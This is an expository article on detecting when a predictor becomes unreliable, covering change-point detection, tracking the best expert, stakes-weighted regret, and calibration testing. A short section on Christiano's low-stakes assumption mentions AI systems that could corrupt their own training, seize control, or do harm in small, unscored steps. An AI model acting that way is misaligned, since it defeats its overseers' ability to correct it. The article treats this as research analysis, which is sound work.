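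This method gives a false alarm about once every 5,000 rounds, and about half of the false alarms fall on critical rounds. It catches a shift of 3 on a critical round 96 per cent of the time, while a fixed threshold with the same overall false alarm rate would catch it 29 per cent of the time. The method requires knowing which rounds are critical before the signal arrives, and it suits someone who can manage without the predictor in a tenth of critical rounds.

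Optimising for the worst case can reduce the chance of catching a change in a critical round. Moustakides shows that when signals are clearer in some rounds than in others, the best worst-case rule sets each round's threshold so that the chance of catching a change is the same in every round. Suppose a switch shifts the signal by 4 standard deviations in odd rounds and 2 in even rounds, with γ = 1,000. A fixed threshold of 3.09 catches 82 per cent of switches that start in odd rounds and 14 per cent of those that start in even rounds, while the worst-case rule catches 19 per cent in both. The fixed threshold is therefore better if the critical round is known to be odd.

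### Changes that last only a few rounds

A predictor may fail briefly and then recover, as when debris blocks a river gauge for an hour. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) points out that average delay has little meaning here, because the monitor may miss the change entirely. The natural measure is the chance of an alarm within a set number of rounds.

Safety engineers apply the same measure to faults that last. Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS*, study satellite navigation, where standards specify how quickly a receiver must warn its user. They count an alarm after that deadline as a miss, even if the fault continues. They treat a fault shorter than the permitted delay as less dangerous because its effect is limited. That reasoning fails when most of a predictor's stakes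 fall in one round, because a fault lasting only that round can cause almost all the possible loss.

The rule adds up the log-likelihood ratios from the last m rounds and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. For the normal signal, this amounts to adding up the last m readings. A shift of μ in each reading moves the sum by μ√m standard deviations. With the threshold at 3.09 standard deviations, false alarms are at least 1,000 rounds apart on average. A shift of 1 that lasts nine rounds then has at least a 46 per cent chance of being detected by the ninth round, the same as a shift of 3 in a single round. Raising that chance to 97 per cent takes 25 rounds.

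If the length of the change is random, a variant of CUSUM can be optimal. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the change has the same probability ϱ of ending after each round. The best rule then multiplies the CUSUM statistic by 1 − ϱ every round, which discounts older evidence. In simulations with a shift of 2 and at most a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any 20 rounds, this rule caught 37 per cent of changes when they lasted five rounds on average, and 78 per cent when they lasted 20. A moving sum caught 35 and 64 per cent, but it did better than the CUSUM variant when the length was fixed and known.

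Tajer and Heydari maximise the average chance of an alarm within a fixed window after the change, giving more weight to change dates that the monitor is more likely to reach without a false alarm. The best rule uses only evidence for changes recent enough to still be within the window. They compared it with the standard rules for a two-round window, a shift of 1 and an average run length of about 100. At the worst change date they tested, the best rule raised an alarm within the window 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with 17.6 per cent for Shewhart, 9.9 for CUSUM and 2.3 for Shiryaev–Roberts. The Shewhart rule therefore does almost as well as the best rule when the window is this short, although it ignores the previous signal.

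Their theory also gives a threshold for the window's length, which is log γ divided by the KL divergence. If the window exceeds this threshold by some fixed percentage, the chance of catching the change in time approaches certainty as γ grows, but that chance may fall to zero if the window stays the same length. The KL divergence of the normal signal is μ²/2, so with γ = 1,000 the threshold is about 14 rounds for a shift of 1 and 1.5 rounds for a shift of 3. These are rough guides, because the chance approaches certainty slowly.

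### Switches that depend on what has been observed

A predictor may become unreliable at a time that depends on the history available to the monitor. For example, a lender may retrain a credit model after a run of defaults, and MI5 waited to use GARBO for its main deception until the Germans had received many accurate reports from him.

*Sequential change detection revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) lets the probability that a change begins next depend on everything observed so far. Shiryaev's random change time is the special case in which that probability does not depend on the observations. Pollak's 1985 measure also assumes this independence. It takes the worst date for the change but averages over what the monitor might have seen before then. Lorden's measure takes the worst prior observations as well as the worst date, so it covers a change that occurs only after a particular sequence of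 observations.

Such timing can slow CUSUM down, but it does not affect the Shewhart rule, whose next decision does not depend on earlier signals. The model requires the change to begin before the next signal arrives, so it does not cover a switch that depends on that signal.

Statisticians often criticise Lorden's measure as too pessimistic. Moustakides replies that the alternatives are less pessimistic because they assume a more limited kind of change. He also warns that a simulation with arbitrarily chosen change dates makes the independence assumption too, and so favours rules designed for it. The assumption also gains less than one might expect, because Tze Leung Lai proved a lower bound for Pollak's measure similar to Lorden's, as *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) recounts.

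Knowing what can trigger a switch speeds up detection. In Moustakides's example, sensors continuously record the vibrations of a building that only an earthquake can damage. An extended version of CUSUM checks only for changes that start at an earthquake. Suppose damage shifts the signal by one standard deviation per unit of time, earthquakes come every 100 units on average, and γ is 1,000. The paper's formulas then give a worst-case average delay of 4.7 units, compared with 10.5 for ordinary CUSUM. Detection would improve similarly for a predictor that can switch only on critical rounds, but a delay of 4.7 rounds is still too long to catch the switch on the critical round that triggered it.

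### When the change is small

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's bound on detection delay to the point where a language model starts to make things up. The paper estimates that its signal has a KL divergence of about 3.5 per token (a word or part of a word). With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the bound is only about 1.3 tokens.

As the changed behaviour approaches the old, the KL divergence approaches zero and the bound grows without limit. For the normal signal, the bound is 2 log γ / μ², so halving the shift μ quadruples it. With γ = 10,000, the bound is about 18 rounds for a shift of 1, 1,800 for a shift of 0.1 and 184,000 for a shift of 0.01.

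The last figure describes the bound and is not a forecast of the actual delay, since a false alarm would usually come first. As the shift shrinks, the Shewhart rule's chance of catching it on the first round falls towards 1/γ, which is the rule's chance of a false alarm in a round with no shift.

The divergence here measures the change in the signal, which may differ from the change in accuracy. If the monitor tracks outcomes, a small divergence from a 99 per cent baseline means only a small loss of accuracy. But a warning signal may barely change even when the predictor fails completely.

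## Combining experts when the best one changes

A monitor can signal that a predictor may have become unreliable, but not what to use instead. Someone with several predictors can rely partly on each and shift towards whichever is doing better. This approach is called prediction with expert advice. Its guarantees hold for every possible sequence of outcomes, so they don't depend on exchangeability or on any probability distribution over outcomes.

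In this theory, an expert is any source of predictions, such as a person, a credit model or a fixed rule. In each round, a learner assigns K experts weights that add up to 1. Each expert then receives a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner's loss is the weighted average of these losses. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight.

### Exponential weights

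The standard algorithm, Hedge, starts with equal weights. After each round it multiplies every expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a learning rate, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again.

A short argument limits its regret. Leave out the rescaling, so that the total weight shrinks over time. If the best expert's total loss is L*, that expert still has weight e^(−ηL*)/K at the end, so the total is at least that large. But a round in which the learner loses p multiplies the total by at most e^(−ηp + η²/8), by Hoeffding's inequality. Putting the two facts together over T rounds gives

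regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

The best choice of η makes the right-hand side √(T ln K / 2). With ten experts, this bound is 107 after 10,000 rounds, or about 0.01 per round, and it falls to about 0.001 per round after a million. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, note that no algorithm can improve on √T growth for bounded losses in general. For some curved losses, including log loss, the bound is a fixed multiple of ln K however long the sequence is, as it was for Bayesian mixtures.

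### How past success becomes inertia

Suppose expert A has been right for 10,000 rounds, while expert B has failed in 200 of them. A then starts failing in every round, and B stops failing. With learning rate η, Hedge gives A e^(200η) times as much weight as B at the change, and each further round divides that ratio by e^η. The weights are therefore equal after 200 rounds, whatever the learning rate. With η = 0.1, A has about 485 million times B's weight at the change, and Hedge loses about 200 units before most of the weight is on B.

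If A's accuracy falls only to 90 per cent and B still fails in 2 per cent of rounds, A's lead shrinks by 0.08 per round and lasts for 2,500 rounds. The CUSUM monitor described earlier would raise an alarm about A after at most about 80 outcomes on average.

Hedge's guarantee holds in both cases. After 200 rounds of failure, A and B have the same total loss, and Hedge's total is about the same as theirs. The problem is that the guarantee compares Hedge with a single expert, when following A and then B would have given a total loss 200 lower.

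### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, compare the learner with the best sequence of experts instead. They divide the rounds into segments, allow a different best expert in each, and limit the learner's extra loss relative to the best such division. Their algorithm, fixed share, does not identify the division, and it needs only one weight per expert. Each round has four steps:

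1. The learner predicts with its current weights.
2. The experts' losses arrive.
3. The learner multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss) and rescales, as in Hedge.
4. The learner takes a fraction α of every weight and divides what it has collected equally among all K experts.

The last step keeps every weight at or above α/K, so the leader never has more than K/α times the weight of any other expert. If the leader begins to fail in every round while another expert makes no errors, their weights become equal within ln(K/α)/η rounds, however long the leader had been reliable. With two experts, α = 0.001 and η = 0.1, this is about 76 rounds.

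Recovery is faster in the example because B failed only occasionally and sharing kept B's weight at about a fifth. Fixed share gives A and B equal weight about 15 rounds after the change and loses about 17 units, compared with 200 for Hedge.

The price comes in the stable period. If B's 200 failures are evenly spaced, keeping a fifth of the weight on B costs about 43 units over the first 10,000 rounds, compared with 7 for Hedge. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove a bound that shows each cost separately. Against any sequence of experts with m switches, the regret is at most

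(ln K)/η + ηT/8 + (m/η) ln(K/α) + ((T − 1 − m)/η) ln(1/(1−α)).

The first two terms are the same as Hedge's. The third adds about 76 units for every switch in the example, and the fourth adds 0.01 units for every round without one. Reducing α a hundredfold would cut the fourth term from 100 units to 1 per 10,000 rounds, while adding only 46 rounds to the slowest possible recovery. CUSUM has a similarly favorable tradeoff, since its delay grows only with the logarithm of the average run length.

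The resemblance arises because share algorithms amount to running exponential weights over whole sequences of experts, with a prior that makes switches rare (Hu, 2026, *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share*). The fraction α plays the same role as the switch probability ρ in Shiryaev's rule, and the third and fourth terms come from having to specify one sequence among all the possible ones.

With η and α set in advance to suit T and m, the bound is of order √(Tm log(KT)). For ten experts, 10,000 rounds and four switches, the bound is about 522, nearly five times Hedge's bound against a single expert. Jun and Ohn give a much smaller order, m log(KT), for curved losses such as log loss.

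### Performance on every interval

Adaptive regret is the largest amount by which the learner's loss exceeds that of the best expert on any interval of consecutive rounds, so it does not require specifying where the segments begin. Good performance in the first year does not offset regret in the second.

A bound on adaptive regret also gives a bound on switching regret. A sequence with m switches has m + 1 segments, each of them an interval, so the switching regret is at most m + 1 times the adaptive regret. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that fixed share, tuned for intervals of up to τ rounds, has regret of at most √((τ/2) ln(eKτ)) on each of them. With ten experts, this bound is 104.4 for an interval of 2,000 rounds. The 10,000 rounds above consist of five such intervals, so the bound on their total regret is 522, the same as before.

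For shorter intervals, the bound is larger relative to the most the learner could lose. It is 20 for 100 rounds and 5.3 for ten. For a single round, a slightly tighter version gives 1.07, which exceeds the maximum possible loss. A better analysis could not bring the single-round bound near zero, because with two experts, one must have at least half the weight, and if that expert fails while the other succeeds, the learner's regret is at least one half.

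### Recent work on tracking

The guarantees so far assume that the learner sees every expert's loss. Often it sees only the loss of the expert it followed, just as a patient who takes one treatment never learns what another would have done. The learner must then sometimes try experts with poor records to check whether they have improved. More frequent trials detect a change sooner but waste more rounds if nothing changes.

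*Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) shows how an opponent can exploit this. One option always has a loss of 1/2. The other usually has a loss of 1 but sometimes drops to 0 for a while, and the opponent raises it back to 1 as soon as the learner tries that option. Each trial therefore adds to the learner's loss and brings almost no benefit. If the learner keeps its regret against the best single option to order √T, then with S changes its regret against the best sequence must be at least of order S√T. A learner designed only to limit regret against the best sequence could achieve order √(ST), which is ten times smaller for 100 changes.

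The opponent's advantage depends on watching the learner. *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (Zhang, 2026) proves that if all losses are fixed in advance, one algorithm can be close to optimal for every number of switches without knowing that number. The algorithm starts with a low learning rate and uses about half the rounds to test whether moving weight towards another option would have helped. When the measured improvement passes a threshold, it restarts with twice the learning rate. The proof settles a question open since 2019, but it does not cover a predictor such as GARBO, whose controllers could read the replies to his reports and adjust what he sent next.

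Gradual drift has no single switching moment, so the best comparison is a target that moves a little each round. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that any algorithm with a regret bound for switching targets also has one for drifting targets. The proof replaces the drifting target with a random one that jumps rarely but equals it on average in every round. For general convex losses, the resulting bound is of order √(T(1+P)), where P is the total distance the drifting target moves. Approximating the drifting target with a non-random one that stays constant between jumps gives a worse bound, of order T^(2/3)P^(1/3).

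If the same few experts keep returning to the lead, as two credit models might in alternating booms and crashes, the learner can do better by remembering them. With 1,000 experts and 20 switches, naming a new expert at each switch takes about 145 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If the switches only alternate between two experts, naming the pair and which one comes first takes about 14. Efficient algorithms for a finite list of experts have used this since 2002. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan, 2026) shows that the improvement is harder to achieve when the learner chooses from a continuous d-dimensional space. For a common class of curved losses, a learner with unlimited computing time can keep the extra loss from k switches between two points to about d + k. If a standard conjecture about hard problems on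 random networks holds, every fast algorithm has an extra loss of nearly k√d in some cases.

In Hu's method, a neural network uses past losses to set how much weight is shared and which experts receive it. When η = 0.1, sharing equally among 1,000 experts adds 69 units to the loss from a switch. Sending half of the shared weight to the expert that is about to lead adds only 7. In Hu's simulations, the method had the lowest average regret in all seven kinds of changing data. The network can favor the next leader only if past losses contain some hint of which expert that will be.

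Changing a decision may also carry a penalty, as when a firm replaces a supplier. *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* (2026) adds a fixed penalty for each change and proves that the regret of an existing family of methods can grow in proportion to T unless the methods restart. The paper's own method tracks a changing target almost as well as if there were no penalty.

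### When one round dominates

All these bounds count rounds equally. To allow for stakes, multiply the losses in round t by s_t. Hedge's argument still works, but the term ηT/8 becomes (η/8) Σ s_t², and the best choice of η gives

stakes-weighted regret ≤ √(ln K / 2) × √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_T²).

The second square root is never smaller than the largest single stake. If 2,000 rounds each have a stake of 1, it is 45, and the bound for ten experts is 48, or 2.4 per cent of the total stakes. If 1,000 rounds have a stake of 1 and one critical round has a stake of 1,000, the total is still 2,000, but the square root is 1,000.5 and the bound is 1,074. With eight or more experts, a learner could therefore lose the full 1,000 on the critical round, even though some expert was right, without exceeding the bound.

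With two experts, the bound is 589. This limits the damage, but only because Hedge uses a learning rate of about 0.0024, at which the experts' records barely affect their weights. If A was right in all 1,000 ordinary rounds and B failed in 20 of them, A enters the critical round with 51 per cent of the weight and B with 49. The learner then loses about half the critical stakes whichever expert fails.

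A better algorithm would not remove the dependence on the largest stake. Abernethy, Bartlett and colleagues solve a related game exactly in *Optimal Strategies and Minimax Lower Bounds for Online Convex Games*. In each round, the learner picks a point in a ball of radius 1, in three or more dimensions, and an opponent picks the direction and size of the loss, up to a limit s_t that both know in advance. The opponent's best strategy is to choose a loss of the maximum size, at right angles to both the learner's point and the sum of earlier losses. The learner then neither gains nor loses in any round, but by Pythagoras's theorem the best fixed point would have gained √(Σ s_t²). This is the learner's regret when both sides play optimally, and for the stakes above it would be 1,000.5.

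V'yugin (2010), in *Online Learning in Case of Unbounded Losses Using the Follow Perturbed Leader*, shows that whether a learner can keep its regret low depends on each round's scaled fluctuation, which is the round's share of all the stakes up to and including that round. If these shares shrink towards zero at a known rate as the stakes accumulate, a suitable algorithm's average regret per unit of stakes also goes to zero. If the shares stay close to 1, every algorithm can do badly. V'yugin proves this by making each round's stakes many times larger than all the earlier stakes combined and giving the loss to whichever of two experts the learner is more likely to follow. The learner's expected regret then stays close to half the total stakes.

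Such growth is extreme, but a single round with large stakes causes the same difficulty. Suppose two experts have perfect records and exactly one will fail on the critical round. This is Goodman's problem with experts in place of hypotheses. In the worst case, the learner loses at least half the stakes on that round.

The result is worse if all the experts fail together. Regret measures loss relative to the experts, so if they all fail on a round with stakes of 1,000, the learner loses 1,000 and its regret for that round is zero. Experts are likely to fail together when they share data or equipment, as credit models fitted during the same boom do.

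On yes-or-no questions, adding an expert that always contradicts the others would ensure that one expert was right, but it would help the learner little. If that expert had been wrong in every ordinary round, fixed share with the settings above would give it about 0.5 per cent of the weight on the critical round. The learner would still lose about 995 of the 1,000 units, and most of that loss would now count as regret because one expert was right. An option to decline the round can help more if the learner has some reason to use it then.

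### The low-stakes assumption

In 2021 Paul Christiano proposed studying AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, under the assumption that the situation is low-stakes, which rules out critical rounds. A situation is low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The assumption also excludes systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize control, because retraining could not correct them afterwards.

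Christiano's formal version resembles a regret bound. The goal is a total value within about ρk√T of what a well-aligned system would achieve, where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that one decision can matter if the system behaves well afterwards, and k is the number of rounds before training can take a decision's results into account. If 10,000 decisions matter by at most 1 each and k is 1, the permitted shortfall is about 100, or 1 per cent of the total at stake. If one of them matters by 1,000, the permitted shortfall rises to about 100,000, or about nine times the total at stake.

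The assumption separates two problems. When stakes are low, developers do not have to foresee every situation, because they can train the system on the decisions that actually arise. The system may do badly for a while after conditions change, but those errors do little harm. That leaves the problem of finding an objective that scores decisions correctly. Christiano thought this was a good problem to tackle first, since it is precise, is no harder than the whole problem, and would be real progress if solved. The other problem, handling catastrophes, was harder even to state. Christiano also acknowledged that the standard regret bounds for this kind of training assume convex losses, which neural networks do not have, so the bound is reasonable to expect for them but has not been proved.

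For other predictors, the assumption describes when good average performance is enough. A river gauge may satisfy it when used to guide daily irrigation, but does not when used to decide whether to evacuate a town. People can sometimes satisfy the assumption by splitting a large decision into smaller ones. For example, a lender might replace one loan of 1,000 units with 1,000 successive loans of one unit each, which would reduce the bound in the ten-expert example from 1,074 to 48. This works only if the lender learns the outcome of each loan before making the next, and it is not possible for decisions that cannot be divided, such as whether to evacuate a town.

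A low-stakes world could still go badly wrong, because harm can accumulate in small steps. Christiano agreed that even if safeguards split every large change into tiny pieces over thousands of days, AI systems could do great damage if people did not understand what each piece was doing. A regret bound would not reveal this damage, because it covers only recorded losses. If each of 10,000 decisions does 0.01 units of harm that the scoring misses, the harm totals 100 units while the measured regret stays at zero.

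## Calibration, how it is monitored and what passing proves

Regret compares a learner with other predictors. If a predictor states probabilities, an observer can also compare them directly with what happens. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when the forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster uses.

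### Calibration, accuracy and sharpness

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) gives an example in which each day's weather has an 80 per cent chance of matching the previous day's. A forecaster who knows this pattern gives an 80 per cent chance of rain after a rainy day and 20 per cent after a dry one, and is calibrated. A vaguer forecaster who says only 60 or 40 per cent can also be calibrated, if each forecast covers the right mix of days that follow rain and days that follow dry weather. A bolder forecaster who says 100 per cent after a rainy day and 0 per cent after a dry one is not calibrated, because it rains on only 80 per cent of the days with a 100 per cent forecast.

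These forecasters rank differently on accuracy. A common measure is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The informed forecaster scores 0.16, the bold one 0.20 and the vague one 0.24, so the vague forecaster is less accurate than the bold one despite being calibrated. The vague forecaster lacks sharpness, which is how close the stated probabilities are to 0 or 100 per cent. Someone who says 50 per cent every day is also calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

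Good overall calibration can also hide failures at the worst moments. Suppose a river service puts the chance of a flood at 0.1 per cent every day for 10,000 days, and floods occur on ten of them. The service is perfectly calibrated because floods occurred on 0.1 per cent of days. But if all ten floods followed heavy rain upstream, and there was no other heavy rain, a separate check of the days after heavy rain would show a flood on every one, compared with the forecast of 0.1 per cent.

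Checking high-stakes rounds separately leaves few rounds to test. If a forecaster's 90 per cent forecasts come true 90 per cent of the time, the standard error of the success rate over 10 high-stakes rounds is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10), or about 0.09, so anything from seven to ten successes would be unsurprising. A forecaster whose "90 per cent" forecasts come true only 70 per cent of the time has a 15 per cent chance of getting at least nine of the ten right. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 900 high-stakes rounds. Ten rounds are enough to show that the river service is unreliable, but only after it has failed to predict floods.

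### Forecasts of a whole distribution

A central bank may forecast a probability for every possible inflation rate. To check such forecasts, statisticians use the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the forecast gave to a value at or below the actual outcome. If the bank forecast a 10 per cent chance of inflation at or below 1.5 per cent, and inflation turns out to be 1.5 per cent, the PIT value is 0.10. For a calibrated forecaster, PIT values are uniform, or spread evenly between 0 and 1.

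The shape of their histogram helps diagnose the fault. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, explain the equivalent histograms for weather forecasts made up of a set of scenarios. A U-shape means outcomes land in the tails too often, so the forecasts are too narrow. A hump means the forecasts are too wide, and a slope means they are biased in one direction. When a forecast covers many places, forecasters can choose which feature to check, such as how extreme the weather is across all of them.

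A flat PIT histogram does not show that any single forecast was right. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a forecaster who issues an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy of it that a coin toss shifts up or down. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors offset each other, so the PIT values are uniform.

### Testing calibration as outcomes arrive

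The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of uniformity, measures the largest gap between the observed distribution of PIT values and the uniform one. Its error rate holds only if the analyst fixes the number of rounds in advance. An analyst who tests whenever the forecasts look bad will reject sound forecasters too often. Waiting until the end may hide an early bias if a later, opposite bias cancels it out.

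Arnold and colleagues replace the single test with a running bet, using e-values. A sceptic starts with £1 and repeats these steps:

1. The sceptic fits a smooth curve to all the PIT values so far, from a family that includes flat lines, slopes, humps and U-shapes.
2. The next outcome arrives, and the sceptic works out its PIT value.
3. The sceptic's wealth grows or shrinks in proportion to the height of the curve at that value.
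4. If the wealth reaches 1/α, the sceptic rejects calibration at level α.

The area under the curve is 1, so its average height over uniform values is also 1, which makes the bet fair. For example, suppose earlier values have bunched near 0 and 1, and the sceptic has fitted the U-shaped curve 1/(π√(z(1−z))), where z is the PIT value. A value of 0.01 then multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 3.2, and a value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.64. The sceptic makes no bets on the first ten values, because a curve fitted to so few points would be unstable.

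The curve comes from past values, so the sceptic bets on the kind of fault that has already appeared and loses money when the fault changes. This happened with one-day forecasts of wind gusts at Schwerin in northern Germany. By the end of 2011 the sceptic's wealth had passed £10 million. If the forecaster were calibrated, the chance of the wealth ever getting that high would be at most one in ten million. The direction of the bias then reversed, so by the end of the data in 2014 the wealth had fallen almost to zero and the histogram for the whole period looked nearly flat. Falling wealth is therefore not evidence that a forecaster has recovered.

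### When outcomes arrive h periods later

A forecaster who predicts inflation 12 months ahead, every month, makes 11 more forecasts before the first can be checked. A jump in energy prices may make all 12 miss in the same direction, and treating the misses as separate evidence against the forecaster would count one shock up to 12 times.

The correction splits the rounds into h sequences, each containing every h-th round. If h is 3, the first sequence contains rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second starts at round 2, and the third starts at round 3. The sceptic runs a separate bet on each sequence, with its own fitted curve, and averages the wealth from the h bets. This average is a valid e-value at any date fixed in advance.

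The sceptic still cannot stop just because the average is high. By the time one bet is settled, outcomes from the other sequences have revealed part of the answer, and the sceptic could use that information to choose a favourable stopping time. Arnold and colleagues therefore average each sequence's highest wealth so far and raise the threshold from 1/α to e ln(h)/α, where e is about 2.718. At the 1 per cent level, the threshold stays at 100 for one-month forecasts but rises to 299 for three-month forecasts and 675 for 12-month forecasts. Each sequence also has only 1/h of the data, so the test loses power at long horizons.

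### Inflation forecasts through two crises

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied this method to nine models that forecast year-on-year consumer price inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. They used the first 40 per cent of each region's data only for training, then refitted the models every month on all the data up to that point. This left 470 monthly forecasts for the United States, starting in 1986, 305 for Switzerland, starting in 2000, and 175 for the euro area, starting in late 2010. All the data end in April 2025. The study reconstructs what someone monitoring the forecasts would have seen, but it uses the 2025 versions of the data, including any later revisions.

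Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast about 20 economic series jointly from their recent values, failed most clearly. Their forecasts were too narrow in most regions and at most horizons. A dynamic factor model, which condenses the same series into a few common trends, did better but also failed in some cases. The table gives results for one-month forecasts, using the worst-performing version of the Bayesian model.

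| Region and model | Full-sample p-value | Highest e-value | When the evidence built up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Bayesian | 0.31 | 6 × 10³⁰ | 2008–09 |
| US, dynamic factor | 0.10 | 97,000 | 1990s |
| Euro area, Bayesian | 0.16 | 5 × 10²⁹ | 2021–22 |
| Euro area, dynamic factor | 0.82 | 19 million | from late 2022 |
| Switzerland, Bayesian | 0.97 | 20,000 | 2008–09 |
| Switzerland, dynamic factor | 0.06 | 1.4 | never |

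The full-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject calibration at the 5 per cent level in any of these six cases, although the sequential test decisively rejected it in five. In the euro area, the dynamic factor model's e-value stayed near 1 for most of the period, rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, when the forecasts proved too narrow, and then levelled off. The full-sample test pooled those two years with more than a decade of good forecasts, which diluted the evidence against calibration.

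In the United States, the same model's forecasts were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s. As at Schwerin, the sceptic's wealth grew while the forecasts were too wide and shrank while they were too narrow. A simpler model, which forecasts the average of the last 20 months, had a US e-value that reached 10³⁴ by growing in calm periods but fell sharply in 2008–09 and again in 2021–23. This is probably because its forecasts were too wide in calm periods, so the sceptic was betting against large surprises when they came.

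Grob and colleagues say the sequential test immediately detected the simple models' failures during the pandemic shock. But evidence against a model can build only after outcomes have gone against its forecasts. For three-month forecasts in the euro area, the e-value of the worst Bayesian model passed its threshold by mid-2021. For one-month forecasts, the evidence against the dynamic factor model did not begin to climb until more than a year later. Anyone using that model would have had no warning through much of the surge.

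The sequential test also missed some faults. One simple forecast treats the last 20 monthly inflation rates as equally likely values for the next. In the euro area, 46 per cent of one-month outcomes fell into the lowest or highest of the 21 possible rank positions, compared with about 10 per cent for a calibrated forecast, yet the e-value never rose above 1. At longer horizons, the full-sample test sometimes rejected models that the sequential test did not, such as the US forecast that inflation would stay the same. But those rejections are hard to interpret because the full-sample test assumes independent values, and values from overlapping forecasts are not independent.

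The study covers 108 combinations of model, region and horizon, so a threshold of 100 could produce about one false rejection even if every model were calibrated. Raising the threshold to 10,800 for one-month forecasts, and in proportion for longer ones, would keep the chance of any false rejection at 1 per cent. The euro-area results in the table are well above that threshold, but the e-values against two simple euro-area models, 1,210 and 200, are below it.

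### Conformal test martingales

Testing PIT values requires a forecast distribution. If a predictor gives only a single answer, an observer can instead compute a conformal p-value, which ranks the latest error against the earlier ones to show how unusual it is. If the new error is the largest of 100, the p-value is a random number between 0 and 0.01, and if it is the second largest, the p-value is between 0.01 and 0.02. When the rounds are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, and the p-values are independent and uniform. A sceptic can bet against their uniformity just as with PIT values, and the resulting wealth is called a conformal test martingale.

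In the running example, the first failure after 10,000 clean rounds would have a p-value below one in 10,000. A sceptic who had bet on small p-values could multiply their money many times in that round. That would be strong evidence of a change, but it would come only once the failure had happened. A long good record also slows this test, as it does one-off tests, so the sceptic has to keep starting new bets.

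These bets test whether errors are exchangeable, not whether the predictor is accurate. A model whose inflation forecasts are always two percentage points too low has exchangeable errors and will pass. The evidence also stops growing soon after a switch, because large errors are no longer unusual in a record that contains many of them. Arnold and colleagues note that conformal tests check the same uniformity as their own tests, but often to detect different faults.

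### Adaptive conformal inference

Errors can also be used to correct forecasts. An ordinary conformal interval that aims to contain the outcome 90 per cent of the time extends as far as the 90th percentile of past errors. It works if the rounds are exchangeable, and it may fail badly after a switch. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, widens the interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. Let a_t be the miss rate that the method aims for in round t, and let m_t be 1 if the interval misses and 0 if it does not. With a long-run target of 10 per cent and a step size γ, the rule is

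a_{t+1} = a_t + γ(0.1 − m_t).

Adding up these steps over T rounds shows that the number of misses differs from 0.1T by exactly (a₁ − a_{T+1})/γ. This difference is bounded because a_t cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. If a_t falls below 0, the method issues an interval that covers every possible outcome and cannot miss, so a_t rises again. If it rises above 1, the method issues an empty interval, which must miss, so a_t falls. With γ = 0.01 and a₁ = 0.1, there will be between 910 and 1,010 misses in 10,000 rounds, whatever the outcomes are and even if their pattern changes often.

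That guarantee gives every round equal weight, whatever the stakes. Suppose every tenth round is critical, and the interval misses in all of those rounds and no others. Each miss lowers a_t by 0.009, and the next nine hits raise it by a total of 0.009, so a_t returns to its earlier value. Coverage is exactly 90 per cent overall, 100 per cent in ordinary rounds and zero in critical ones. If only ten of the 10,000 rounds are critical, the guarantee allows the interval to miss in all ten and in about 1,000 others.

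Running a separate copy of the method on the critical rounds would help little. With the same settings, ten misses in a row would lower a_t only from 0.10 to 0.01, so the method could miss every critical round before it began issuing intervals that cannot miss.

### Passing without knowing anything

Adaptive conformal inference achieves its coverage without any knowledge of what produces the outcomes, and a forecaster can give calibrated probabilities without that knowledge too. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, recount Dawid's 1982 proof that a forecaster who states the true probabilities will eventually be calibrated. In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about what produces the outcomes can also be calibrated, on every possible sequence of outcomes, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

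The forecaster must randomise, because an opponent who saw each forecast before choosing the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50 per cent and keep the day dry otherwise. Randomising after the opponent has chosen prevents this. Jain and Perchet use a theorem of David Blackwell's to prove a related result. A forecaster who knew the odds of rain each day could keep the calibration error small by announcing the nearest value on a fine grid. By Blackwell's theorem, a forecaster who could meet this kind of target by knowing the odds can also meet it in the long run without knowing them, by randomising in response to past errors.

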